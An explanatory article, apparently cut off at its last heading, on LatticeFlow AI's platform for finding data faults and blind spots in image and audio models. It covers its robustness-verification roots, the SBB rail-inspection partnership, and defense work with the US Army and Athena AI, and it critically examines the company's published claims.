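# LatticeFlow AI's platform for assessing AI models and data

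## Why accurate models fail in use, and how LatticeFlow began, 2020–2021

LatticeFlow AI is a company in Zurich that tests AI systems for other organizations. It sells a software platform and technical assessments, which are sets of tests that a customer can compare with stated requirements. The company now aims these products at people responsible for AI risk and compliance in large organizations. Much of its recent work concerns language models, such as the measure of political bias it announced in *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026). It started, however, with engineers who had trained a model to analyze images and did not know whether they could rely on it outdoors.

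### How a good average hides a bad failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway trains a model to detect cracks in photographs of rails and tests it on 10,000 images. The model is right on 98% of the 9,800 images of dry track but only 40% of the 200 images of wet track, which is worse than tossing a coin. It therefore classifies 9,604 dry images and 80 wet ones correctly, for an overall score of 96.84%. With the same accuracy on wet track as on dry, it would have scored 98%. The failure on wet track lowers the overall score by 1.16 percentage points, and an engineer who sees only that score could easily attribute the difference to a few hard images.

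The wet images form a slice, a subset of the data whose members share a feature. Rain is a blind spot of this model, a recognizable kind of input on which it fails much more often than its overall score suggests. Once someone has marked which images are wet, the model's score on the slice is easy to calculate. Usually, though, nobody has marked them or knows in advance whether the feature that matters is rain, rust, tunnels or one particular camera. Scores on small slices are also imprecise. With 200 wet images, a measured 40% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 33% and 47%. With 20 wet images, the range would run from about 20% to 60%, so the engineer could suspect a problem but not be confident of it.

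If the same model is used on a train in a rainy November, when half the images are wet, its accuracy falls to 69%, although the model has not changed. This is called distribution shift, which means that the conditions of use differ from those in the training data. Here only the proportion of wet images changed, so the slice scores were enough to predict the drop. If the dataset contains no images of snow, the test can't measure the model's accuracy in snow.

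Some blind spots start in the data. Data quality covers whether a dataset is correctly labeled, readable, representative of the conditions of use and free of leakage (test images that nearly duplicate training images and so inflate the score). The invented model may fail in the rain because only 2% of its images were wet, or because labelers mistook wet streaks for cracks, in which case more training on the same labels would not help.

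A related property, robustness, is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs change in ways that should not matter. For example, a raindrop on the lens should not change whether a model detects a cracked rail. Slice scores compare a model's performance on different photographs, some wet and some dry, whereas a robustness test can alter a single photograph and check whether the model's answer changes.

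### Proving that an answer will not change

LatticeFlow's founders had worked on a stricter version of that test in a research group at ETH Zurich. Trying a thousand altered photographs can show only that those thousand cause no error, so the founders looked for ways to prove that no alteration of a given kind could cause an error.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that can prove local robustness for neural networks that classify images. Local robustness means that every input in a stated neighborhood of a given image receives the same label. Petar Tsankov and Martin Vechev, who co-wrote the paper, later co-founded LatticeFlow. One example in the paper is a small picture of a handwritten 8 in which any of the 84 brightest pixels may independently become brighter. That allows more than 10^1154 different pictures, too many to run through the network individually.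 The program encloses the whole set in a geometric shape and passes the shape through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the new shape must contain every value that the real pictures could produce, and it may contain some that they could not. If everything in the final shape has the label 8, then all the pictures do too. The general technique, abstract interpretation, comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs.

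One neuron from the paper's worked example shows how this works and where it can fail. The neuron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 2x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise. For the four input pairs of interest, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), it outputs 0, 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the network's label stays correct as long as this output does not exceed 2.5.

- The simplest enclosing shape is a box, with x₁ anywhere from 0 to 2 and x₂ anywhere from 1 to 3. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ then lies between 2·0 − 3 = −3 and 2·2 − 1 = 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the proof fails. The culprit is the pair (2, 1), which the box contains and the real inputs do not.
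- A zonotope is a tilted shape that records how the inputs move together. Here x₁ = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b and x₂ = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c, where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. Substitution gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5a + b − 0.5c, which cannot exceed 2. The proof succeeds.

A successful proof is therefore a guarantee, but a proof can fail either because the network is at fault or because the shape was too loose. Gehr and colleagues tried the method on ten images from each of two standard collections of small pictures, with six strengths of brightening. They proved useful properties of networks with up to 53,000 neurons. On the larger of the simple networks, their method took minutes, while an earlier tool, Reluplex, took hours. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits AI2 as the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. The ETH group soon improved on AI2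 with DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ extended the zonotope method to more kinds of neuron and made it faster and more precise.

These proofs do not easily extend to rain on a rail. Each proof covers one image and one kind of change, which must be described as a set of numbers. Brightening can be described this way, and Gehr and colleagues expected that rotations and small shifts could be too. Snow lying on a rail has no such simple description. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) addressed certification against changes of that sort, which was still a research subject. A robustness proof also does not show whether the original label was right, so it cannot find mislabeled images that might have caused the model's errors.

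### The company and its first pitch

According to swiss.tech's *Quality control for AI*, the idea and the first tools came from ETH's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab in 2017, and the founders talked to more than 100 companies about unreliable models before deciding to build an automated platform. They incorporated LatticeFlow in July 2020, with Tsankov as chief executive and Pavol Bielik as chief technology officer. The other two founders were the ETH professors Vechev and Andreas Krause, who heads the university's AI center. Tsankov and Vechev had already founded ChainSecurity, which audits the code of blockchain contracts. PwC bought that company in 2020.

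In January 2021 the company announced that it had raised $2.8 million from investors led by the venture firms btov and Global Founders Capital. Startupticker.ch's *LatticeFlow raises $2.8M to enable reliable and trustworthy AI* calls this a Series B round, which must be a mistake. Vechev told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that it was a seed round and that a Series A would follow, as Ilieva reported in *AI Startup Co-founded by Bulgarian Scientists Raises USD 2.8 Million*.

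The founders used the slogan "trustworthy AI" in two senses. In Vechev's sense, which Ilieva also reported and which reflected his work as a researcher, an AI system is trustworthy if its makers can "mathematically ensure" that it behaves as they intend. The product had the more modest aim of assessing the robustness of models and showing engineers how to improve them, according to ETH Zurich's (2021) announcement of the funding round. The announcement gave the example of a driver assistance system that misreads a stop sign because the sun is shining into the camera. Bielik called thorough assessment the first step. According to a later description by swiss.tech, AI teams were still searching enormous datasets by hand for systematic errors, and LatticeFlow wanted to automate the search so that they could fix blind spots before a model went into use.

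That is fault-finding, which can work without proofs but establishes less than a proof would. A tool can show that the rain failure exists by finding it, but the model may still be unsafe if the tool finds nothing.

LatticeFlow has not said in its announcements or on its company page that the platform also runs proofs of the AI2 kind. It did use the research to sell the product. The 2021 funding announcement cites ERAN, the verification system of Vechev's team, and its top score at a 2020 competition for certifying neural networks. A press release in Startupticker.ch's *Swiss AI Award 2022 goes to LatticeFlow* (2022) describes the platform as "based on" the founders' systems for reasoning about deep learning models. That could mean that the product contains a proof engine, or only that the same people built both. The company page lists formal methods, the field to which such proofs belong,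 under the founders' expertise. Without a technical description from the company, it is unclear whether customers receive these proofs, so they are best treated as part of the company's background.

### Rails, rain and scratched lenses

SBB, the Swiss Federal Railways, was the early customer with the best-documented problem. The funding announcement also named the US Army and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. SBB had been working on automatic track inspection for some years before LatticeFlow existed. In *Künstliche Intelligenz auf Schienen*, Schmid, Casutt and Zurkirchen (2019) described how it inspected its rails at the time. About 50 inspectors walked the network looking for more than 250 kinds of fault, and confirmed some 23,000 findings a year, most of them harmless. They were not allowed to walk fast lines such as the Gotthard Base Tunnel while trains were running, so SBB also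 ran diagnostic trains. These carried up to 18 cameras, traveled at up to 200 km/h and collected about 10 gigabytes of data per kilometer. Conventional software raised too many false alarms on the images because mud, ice, leaves, animal droppings and chewing gum collect on the rails.

SBB and the Swiss research center CSEM built a deep learning system to replace that software. Schmid and colleagues reported that, on a test line, it raised the detection rate tenfold and cut false alarms by 50% in the open and 95% in tunnels. They work for the two organizations that built and commissioned the system. The percentages are relative to the older software, so readers can't tell from them how many errors remained in either setting. The difference between the settings still shows how much a result can depend on the slice of data, and SBB could have learned little about either one from a single pooled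 figure.

Labeling was also difficult. Even SBB's experts struggled to choose a class for some categories of fault, and the team discussed every borderline case before labeling it. *Automation of the diagnosis process in the railway system*, a thesis Charif wrote within SBB's inspection project, describes a similar difficulty with cracks in concrete sleepers. In a test on 996 defects, Charif's model produced many false positives, and the labels needed improvement.

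LatticeFlow joined this effort through a partnership with SBB, Siemens and ETH, under way by January 2021. The network has more than 7,500 km of track and 300 tunnels, according to LatticeFlow AI's announcement, *Siemens and Swiss Federal Railways collaborate with LatticeFlow to automate inspection*. Schmid and colleagues put it at about 3,000 km, presumably because they counted routes, many of which have several parallel tracks. A special train with cameras would photograph the rails, and AI models would look for defects. Before handing the task over, SBB wanted to know that the models still recognized defects when the lens was scratched or when raindrops or snow lay on the rails.

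The announcement is fairly vague about who would do what. SBB contributed the models and the inspection task, and LatticeFlow provided the testing platform. "The teams" would first use the platform to assess how reliable the models were, then improve them if necessary. Alongside this work, all the partners would examine current safety standards and how they apply to railways. The final aim was to show that the models were reliable enough for safe use in production. Neither the announcement nor the summary published by Greater Zurich Area, the regional business agency, lists separate duties for Siemens or ETH.

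The review of standards mattered because a good test result alone does not permit a railway to use a model. Someone has to decide what result is good enough, and for which conditions. The partners have not published their conclusions. Years after the announcement, February 2025 slides from safe.trAIn (2025), a research project on driverless regional trains that Siemens coordinated, still listed the lack of any safety standard for AI-based perception in rail and unclear requirements for assessing it. The European project FP3-IAM4RAIL found in its *Whitepaper SafeAI IAM4Rail* (2025) that safety concerns were still holding back AI in railway maintenance.

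No results from the SBB assessment have been published either, whether slice scores for wet, snowy or scratched images or a comparison of the models before and after repair. There is also no announcement that SBB put a model into service because of the tests. LatticeFlow's later study of RailSem19, a public set of railway images, is separate work. Around 2022, swiss.tech still listed SBB among customers trialing the platform. A company profile in Top 100 Swiss Startups' *Top 100 2025* (2025) lists SBB and Siemens among the platform's adopters, but not what they use it for.

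SBB continued to use AI on its track images. In February 2024 its IT chief, Jochen Decker, described a measuring vehicle that films the track at 120 km/h and AI that determines whether a crack is the one found the day before or a new one a few centimeters away, Nordot reported. Decker is not reported to have mentioned LatticeFlow. The CSEM system was already matching cracks from one run to the next in 2019, so this later use is poor evidence that the reliability project succeeded.

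## How the computer-vision platform finds data faults and blind spots, 2022–2024

In October 2022 LatticeFlow raised $12 million in a Series A round led by the venture firms Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean, which brought its total funding to $14.8 million. The announcement, *LatticeFlow Secures $12M to Eliminate AI Data and Model Blind Spots* (AIwire, 2022), named four customers. Siemens Mobility makes trains and signaling, Intenseye and Voxel AI look for safety hazards in workplace camera footage, and Carscan assesses vehicle damage from photographs. All four, like SBB before them, needed image models that would work outside the lab.

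The company's product pages and case studies describe a workflow of roughly six steps:

1. The user imports images or audio, with or without labels, and connects an off-the-shelf or custom model.
2. The platform checks the data for wrong labels, anomalies, leakage and imbalance.
3. It looks for slices on which the model does badly.
4. The user groups the weak examples by cause, for instance all the images in which something blocks the view.
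5. The user corrects labels, removes unusable samples, collects more of a rare kind or alters the training images, which is called augmentation.
6. The user tests the repaired model on the same groups and tracks their scores in later versions.

One example published with the funding news involves photographs of damaged cars. People often point at a scratch when they photograph it, so a model can learn to treat a finger as a sign of damage. AIwire reported that LatticeFlow addressed this with an augmentation that removed the fingers from all the images. A suitable retest would compare the model's scores before and after this change on photographs of damaged cars without fingers and undamaged cars with fingers. The announcement includes no such scores and does not describe the "new, scalable method for targeted data augmentation" it advertises.

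### Four checks on the data

Several of the checks depend on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent its inputs. In a good embedding, two photographs of cracked rails are close together and a photograph of a clean rail is farther away.

LatticeFlow has not published its formula for finding wrong labels, but *Data Integrity*, from the documentation of DataEval, a separate testing toolkit, shows how such a check can work. For each image, DataEval divides the average distance to its nearest neighbors with the same label by the average distance to its nearest neighbors with any other label. If the result is at least 1, it flags the image for human review. For example, an image labeled "crack" that lies an average of 0.9 from the nearest crack images and 0.6 from the nearest clean ones scores 1.5 and is flagged. The label may still be right, since an unusual crack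 can also lie far from the others. The check can also miss errors that labelers make consistently. If they have marked every wet streak as a crack, each streak has neighbors with the same wrong label, so its score stays low.

Anomaly checks measure how much a sample differs from the rest of the dataset. DataEval can flag an image if its brightness is more than three standard deviations from the mean, or if its embedding is unusually far from the center of its cluster. Neither test can distinguish a broken camera frame from a rare situation that the model must handle.

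Leakage gets a guide of its own from Merkli, in *Engineer’s Guide to Automatically Identifying and Mitigating Data Leakage*, published by LatticeFlow. Merkli proposes four checks:

- **Similarity.** The software looks for test samples that nearly repeat training samples. Exact copies are easy to find. Rotated or recolored copies call for a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the image changes little. For two photographs that differ more but show much the same thing, Merkli recommends a dedicated deep learning model.
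- **Group.** All samples from one person or place must stay on the same side of the split. If a camera train passes the same stretch of track several times, those images belong either in the training set or in the test set. An early version of CheXNet, a Stanford model for chest X-rays, broke this rule by splitting scans of the same patient between the two sets. The researchers later corrected it.
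- **Time.** A model must not train on later data and then face a test on earlier data.
- **Target.** The input must not give away the answer. In one collection of X-rays for detecting COVID-19, most of the negative images carried a letter "R", and a model learned to use the letter. Software can collect suspicious features of this kind, but Merkli leaves it to a domain expert to decide which are legitimate.

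The guide explains how an engineer could run these checks, but it does not document what the platform itself runs. On its audio product page, LatticeFlow shows a training clip and a shifted, shortened copy in the validation set, with a similarity score above 0.9. The company attributes the score only to "specialized algorithms".

To detect imbalance, the platform compares distributions and flags shifts between datasets. This would reveal a shortage of wet-track images only if the data included a record of which images show wet track. Otherwise, the user would first have to find those images.

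### Looking for wipers in 8,500 rail scenes

In *Finding and Managing Anomalies*, Yonchev worked through this problem for LatticeFlow using RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 scenes photographed from the front of rail vehicles. Each image comes with a mask that marks which pixels belong to rail tracks, rail lines or the background. Most scenes show a clear view of the track.

Yonchev found two kinds of anomalies at the level of whole images. Some came from the surroundings, such as dark tunnels, rain on the windshield, bridges, or branches and wipers in front of the camera. Others involved the railway itself, including people crossing the track, a tram ahead and construction work. An engineer would normally want to keep these images and perhaps collect more, because such scenes will occur in service.

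Some faults appear only when the software examines each marked object separately. The typical track in RailSem19 is a pair of rails running straight ahead or curving slightly. Among the unusual ones, Yonchev found tracks marked only in part, rail lines labeled as tracks, and single-pixel masks, all annotation faults that should be corrected. Other objects had correct masks but were partly hidden by trees, signs or wipers. A search of whole images can easily miss both groups because the objects are small.

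Yonchev then tried to collect every image in which a wiper blocked the view. The first attempt used a map of the embeddings, flattened to two dimensions for viewing, but the wiper images were scattered across it. Yonchev's explanation is that the flattening ignores what the user is looking for and may lose the patterns of rare samples.

Similarity search starts from one or more examples and retrieves the images whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Yonchev expected it to fail for the same reasons but showed no results. The explanation needs some adjustment here, since similarity search normally uses the full embedding and so does not suffer from the flattening. A more likely problem is that the embedding mostly represents other things. Take an invented embedding with three numbers, for forest, city and wiper:

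- The query, a wiper in front of a forest, is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2).
- A forest without a wiper is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Its cosine similarity to the query is 0.98.
- A wiper in front of a city is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). Its similarity is 0.26.

The search returns the forest and misses the second wiper, although the embedding does contain the information that the user wants.

LatticeFlow addresses this with a feature it calls concepts. The user supplies the same examples, and the platform learns a new representation in which they lie close together. Yonchev describes this representation as sparse, meaning that it uses few features, so that it will generalize to other images. In the invented case, it could keep only the third number, and the two wiper images would then match exactly. But a handful of examples may have more than one thing in common. If all of them were taken in heavy rain, the platform could learn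 "rain" instead of "wiper". According to LatticeFlow's later audio study, concepts also use active learning, in which the software selects more samples for the user to label, and this should help to separate the two.

Yonchev presents the result as a collection of all the wiper occlusions in the dataset. The article gives neither precision, the share of retrieved images that show a blocking wiper, nor recall, the share of such images that the search found. Precision would have been fairly easy to measure by looking through the results, but recall would also have required checking at least a random sample of the images the search left out. The study therefore shows that concepts can return plausible images, but not that the collection is complete. It also reports no model scores, so the wipers are a possible blind spot that nobody has tested yet.

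### What the drops for "house" mean

A second study, LatticeFlow's *Finding and Managing Audio Anomalies*, does report scores. It examines SpeechCommands, which contains over 105,000 one-second clips of people saying one of 35 English words. For the word "house", the embeddings formed four clusters. The largest contained mostly clear recordings, and the model classified 97.15% of them correctly. Relative to the model's overall performance, the article reports drops of 87.07% for mostly silent clips, 40% for truncated words and more than 20% for speech distorted by noise.

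LatticeFlow does not give that overall performance or say whether the drops are relative or in percentage points. If the overall score were 90%, the silent clips would score 2.9% if the 87.07% drop is in percentage points, and 11.6% if it is relative. The truncated clips would score 50% or 54%, respectively. The difference shrinks as the overall score rises, and either way the model failed on nearly all the silent clips. It is also unclear how many mistakes the clusters account for, because LatticeFlow does not give their sizes.

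The largest drop is the least informative about the model, because if a clip labeled "house" contains no speech, the label is wrong or the recording is broken. A model that answered "house" anyway would be worse. The truncated clips are also data errors if the software that prepared the dataset cut them off, but a real device might also miss the start or end of a word. Noise is the clearest case of a condition the model should handle.

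In its conclusion, LatticeFlow attributes some anomalies to faulty preprocessing and others to samples that are hard for the model. It recommends removing the silent clips and collecting or generating more of the hard samples. But it does not report testing a retrained model, which matters because deleting silent clips from the test set would raise the score even if the model stayed the same.

Embeddings worked reasonably well for "house" but failed when LatticeFlow looked for high-pitched voices across the whole dataset. A model that recognizes words benefits from representing silence and speech differently and from ignoring the pitch of a voice. The company again used concepts instead, and again did not report precision or recall.

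### The blind-spot release and Domino

In November 2023 LatticeFlow expanded its model diagnostics with what it called intelligent workflows for finding blind spots. According to the Business Wire release, the tool guides engineers step by step through detecting and assessing them. The company's chief technology officer, Pavol Bielik, had given a talk on the subject that month, *Model Blind Spot Discovery for Better Models* (MLOps Community, 2023). Joosting's *Diagnostic tool eliminates blind spots in AI models* also reproduced an endorsement from the defense company Athena AI.

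LatticeFlow's public materials do not explain how the platform finds data faults and blind spots. On its website, the company attributes the findings to "advanced algorithms and comprehensive analysis" and reports no test of how many blind spots the tool finds or how many of its findings are false alarms. In its audio study, LatticeFlow says it does not cover in detail how it extracts features or which anomaly detection algorithms it used. Its public articles and announcements also do not describe the algorithms that learn concepts, measure similarity to detect leakage, search for blind spots or generate targeted augmentations. The closest available guide to how the blind-spot search might work is academic research on slice discovery, the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly.

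*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, explains one of the best-known methods in three steps. First, Domino embeds each image with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. Second, it clusters the images by their embedding, their correct label and the prediction of the model being tested. The user sets how much the label and prediction count. If their weight is zero, the clusters contain images that merely look alike, but as it rises, they tend to contain similar images on which the tested model made the same kind of mistake. Third, Domino finds phrases whose text embeddings lie close to each cluster and offers them as descriptions.

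The researchers tried Domino on a standard image model that made 155 errors when detecting cars among 50,000 photographs. Domino found slices such as car interiors, racecars and police vehicles, along with one whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

To estimate how many slices Domino misses, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained thousands of models to have known blind spots. In one case, they chose photographs in which people with eyeglasses usually wore neckties. The resulting necktie detector correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Domino found this slice, and the ten images it ranked highest all belonged there. Across the whole experiment, it missed more than 60% of the coherent slices but still did better than the other methods tested.

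Methods that used combined image and text embeddings did 15 percentage points better than those that used the internal activations of the model under test. The weaker result is relevant to LatticeFlow's audio study, which also used features drawn from the model, though it came from different data and algorithms.

### How far to trust a discovered slice

Users can draw the wrong conclusion from a slice even when it looks convincing. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested each description on new images that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below average. Of the testable descriptions, 73% were correct with Domino, 49% with a second method,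 PlaneSpot, and 35% with random samples of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant.

The students did no better when more of the images in a slice fitted their description. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may pick out the failures among photographs of, for example, broccoli on pizza, even if the model recognizes most broccoli on pizza. The three students who saw each slice agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases. LatticeFlow customers therefore have reason to collect new examples of a suspected blind spot before paying to fix it.

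Newer work has made the search more accurate but has not removed these problems. *HiBug2*, a 2025 paper on another slice-discovery method, says that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices "have no ground truths". In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for object detection in which experts defined the slices by hand. Their own method uses a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, and keeps a condition only if errors become more common as images fit it more closely. On average, 73% of its ten highest-ranked samples belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for an older embedding-based method, which they had to adapt to the task. The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers removed all errors outside the defined slices. They also caution that statistical analysis alone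 may not reveal a failure that is scarcely represented in the data, and suggest combining automated search more closely with human reasoning.

Medical images are a good test because hospitals record so much about them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups that their algorithm discovered, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and camera view. So the algorithm revealed gaps that grouping by recorded facts had missed. In two groups that both seemed to consist of patients with tubes or other support devices, the model detected 39% and 15% of the enlarged hearts, and the researchers could not tell how the groups differed. *Beyond Metadata*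 (2026) similarly criticizes discovered groups because they can be hard for clinicians to interpret and only loosely connected to ways of improving the model.

Embeddings may also hide the cause of a failure. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that networks learn to ignore variations such as image noise, so those variations can disappear from the embedding even when they contribute to errors. They instead grouped X-rays by how much of the signal lay in fine detail and how much in broad shading. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some cases nearly twice as much. This supports Yonchev's complaint about embeddings, but if LatticeFlow learns concepts from the same embeddings, it cannot recover information that the embeddings have lost.

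Finding the wiper images also doesn't prove that wipers cause the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using "concepts" in a different sense. Its method works on models that first predict features a person can understand, such as dark skin, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. The researchers can change one feature and see whether the diagnosis changes. They warn that explanations written by a separate language model may be wrong, and that some slices are noise. LatticeFlow's articles describe its concepts as a way to find images that share a feature, so the user still has to establish whether that feature affects the model's output.

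The most direct way to check a suspected fault is to fix it and retest. After finding that detectors often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues retrained one with extra weight on such images. Its average precision for bicycles, a standard detection score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. They did not report a run with extra weight on another group of images, so part of the gain may have come from the training method rather than the choice of images.

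## Defense and identity-check customers, and the first formal assessments, 2021–2024

LatticeFlow already counted the US Army among its customers in January 2021. That September it presented its platform in London at the final of the xTechGlobal AI Challenge, a competition in which the US Army, Navy and Air Force looked for useful AI from foreign companies. LatticeFlow came second and won $50,000, behind MarshallAI of Finland ($70,000) and ahead of Cyber Defence Service ($30,000), according to the Army's own report, *Joint services announce winners of global AI competition* (Sarantinos, 2021). LatticeFlow's (2021) page about the event is headlined "LatticeFlow wins U.S. Army's xTech Global AI Challenge". The Army calls all three "winning companies", so the headline is defensible, but most readers would take it to mean first place.

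The prize shows that military experts thought the idea promising. According to Sarantinos, 75 judges chose ten finalists from 26 white papers, and a smaller panel then heard the finalists' pitches and asked questions. Sarantinos mentions no test of their software on shared data.

### What the 150 measures

In August 2023 LatticeFlow (2023) announced a new approach to building resilient AI, which it credited to a "three-year long strategic engagement" with the US Army. Startupticker dates the start of the engagement to 2021, so the company may have been counting 2021, 2022 and 2023 as three years. LatticeFlow claimed that individual models could lose only a little performance under "environmental disruptions" while the whole system degraded "by 150x", but it gave no unit for that figure.

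The unit appears in *Toward Mission-Critical AI* (Linkov, Stoddard and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Igor Linkov of the US Army Corps of Engineers presented at a NATO-hosted conference that spring. Six of its nine authors worked for the Army, which also funded part of the research, and two were LatticeFlow's founders Bielik and Tsankov. The paper's four case studies used public datasets and a driving simulator, so they provide no direct evidence about any system the Army operates.

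The figure of 150 comes from the simulated car. Several AI models interpret its sensor data and estimate, for example, the state of a traffic light, the distance to an obstacle and the car's angle to the road. A controller uses these estimates to set the throttle, steering and brake. Linkov and colleagues compared the throttle and brake commands with the ideal ones by calculating the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. Then they added noise to the sensor data.

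| Command | Normal mean squared error | Noise on one sensor at a time | Disruption of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0.071 | 4% worse | up to 5 times worse |
| Brake | 0.046 | 27% worse | up to 150 times worse |

The figure of 150 is therefore the worst reported growth in the squared error of the brake command, not a 150-fold increase in crashes. Squaring also makes the growth look larger. If the error in a command grows from 0.05 to 0.6, it becomes 12 times as large, but the squared error becomes 144 times as large. Linkov and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal measure would be the number and severity of accidents.

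Even as a squared error, the figure is hard to interpret. 150 times 0.046 is 6.9, but brake commands in CARLA, the simulator used, normally run from 0 to 1, so the mean squared error could not exceed 1, about 22 times its starting value. Perhaps the controller's raw output had no such limit, or perhaps "up to" refers to the worst single moment. The paper does not explain this, and it seems safest to conclude only that braking became much worse.

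The announcement also misdescribes the comparison. To create the disturbances, the researchers adapted a method for attacking neural networks, in which software searches for tiny changes that do the most damage. The disturbances were not rain or fog. The researchers set the limit at 1/255, which in the usual version of the attack lets each color value in an image change by one step out of 255. They measured the final commands in both tests, so the 4% and 27% are not scores for individual models. For the second test, they write only that they applied the same disruptions to the whole system, including the controller. They may have added noise at every stage, or chosen noise that would mislead the final command, which an enemy might manage but bad weather is unlikely to do.

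A system can also be less reliable than its parts simply because all of them must work. Suppose three models must all be right for the car to brake correctly, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are then right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases, so the failure rate rises from 5% to about 14%. This cannot explain a factor of 150, because the chain fails only when at least one model fails, so three equally reliable models can at most triple the failure rate. But the squared error of a command is a different quantity from a failure rate, and a controller can magnify small mistakes. If it brakes hard for an obstacle 10 meters away but not for one at 11, a one-meter error in the estimate can change the command completely.

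LatticeFlow also claimed that the work "showcased the ability to build resilient autonomous agents". The paper describes a test that exposed a weakness, but does not show that a repaired car coped better. It defines resilience partly by how quickly a system recovers, but reports no recovery times.

### Airplanes over cities and people in fog

Another case study is closer to the platform's usual work and helps show whether a suspected feature causes the errors. Linkov and colleagues trained a standard detector on satellite images containing computer-generated airplanes. It found 97.7% of the airplanes in the test set, although about a third of its detections were false. They then generated new versions of the images, changing only one thing at a time. Turning the airplanes made no real difference, and stronger lighting caused a few misses, but with a city in the background the detector found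 only 75% of the airplanes. Since everything else stayed the same, this is better evidence that the background causes the misses than a lower score on ordinary city photographs would be, though it depends on the generated images being realistic.

The importance of such a weakness depends on the mission. In a third study, on detecting people with thermal cameras, the researchers divided more than a million images into 13 scenarios, based on conditions such as temperature, rain and whether the person was partly hidden. They estimated from the data how likely each scenario was, and a human decision-maker set its importance. Each model's overall score used both.

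In an invented example, detector A finds 95% of people in clear weather and 60% in fog, while detector B finds 90% and 80%. If fog gets 10% of the weight, A scores 91.5% and B 89%. If fog gets 30%, A scores 84.5% and B 87%. A commander who expects fog could reasonably choose B, despite its lower average on the original test. A mission in a different climate would need different weights.

### Athena AI's targeting software

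Athena AI is an Australian company that makes software to help soldiers decide what they may attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that these people or objects cannot be targeted. Humans remain responsible for the decision. Bornstein works for Athena AI, whose team developed a 70-page legal and ethical framework with help from lawyers and philosophers. Athena AI (2023) also advertises the product as a way "to speed up sensor to effector links", that is, to shorten the time between detecting a target and using a weapon against it.

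In LatticeFlow's November 2023 release about blind spots, Athena AI's head of AI, Rahul Kota, credited the platform with revealing systematic errors. Kota said that fixing them increased accuracy by 23% "for some challenging classes in one of our models", and that Athena AI could check annotations three times as fast.

The 23% figure comes from comparing a model before and after repair, which neither the SBB announcement nor LatticeFlow's audio study did. But Kota did not give the starting accuracy, the classes or the size of the test set, or say whether the 23% is in percentage points. Scores are also missing for the other classes, on which the model may have become worse.

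An undated customer story from LatticeFlow describes Athena AI's work on a model that detects small vehicles in drone footage and distinguishes civilian from military ones. LatticeFlow reports that Athena AI cut its training data by 75% "while not reducing model performance", trained four times as fast and saved up to 544 hours a quarter, roughly the working time of one full-time employee. The faster training follows from the smaller dataset, because a model generally trains about four times as fast on a quarter of the data.

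LatticeFlow gives neither the original size of the dataset nor any performance score from before or after the cut. A comparison with a randomly chosen quarter of the images would also have been useful, because consecutive frames of drone video are often nearly identical and a random selection might have worked almost as well. But careless pruning could remove the few examples of a rare vehicle without much effect on the average score.

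LatticeFlow goes further on its sales page, *AI You Can Trust for Mission-Critical Defense Operations*, claiming that the platform enabled Athena AI to "eliminate critical misclassification errors", but it supplies no error counts.

If the gains are real, the software recognizes certain things better in the test images. That is valuable for something like a white flag, but whether it makes an attack safer also depends on what the operator does with the information. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this with 81 Australian military cadets. The cadets watched videos of a stranger near friendly troops and had to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some videos had labels imitating those of Athena AI, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect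 labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' choices.

The researchers suggest that the cadets were confident in what they saw, but warn against assuming that soldiers in battle would behave the same way. An operator looking at a vehicle a few pixels wide has less to go on and may rely more on the label. Dobos and colleagues also discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgment too much, which would make a wrong label more dangerous.

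Recognizing an object correctly may not answer the legal question either. In the cadets' scenario, civilians also carried weapons, so a rifle alone was not enough to identify an enemy. Roberson and colleagues also point out that anyone attacking a moving vehicle must keep reassessing the likely harm to people and buildings nearby. A more accurate vehicle detector can help with that judgment, but its accuracy score does not measure the quality of the judgment.

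### Assessing a car-leasing model

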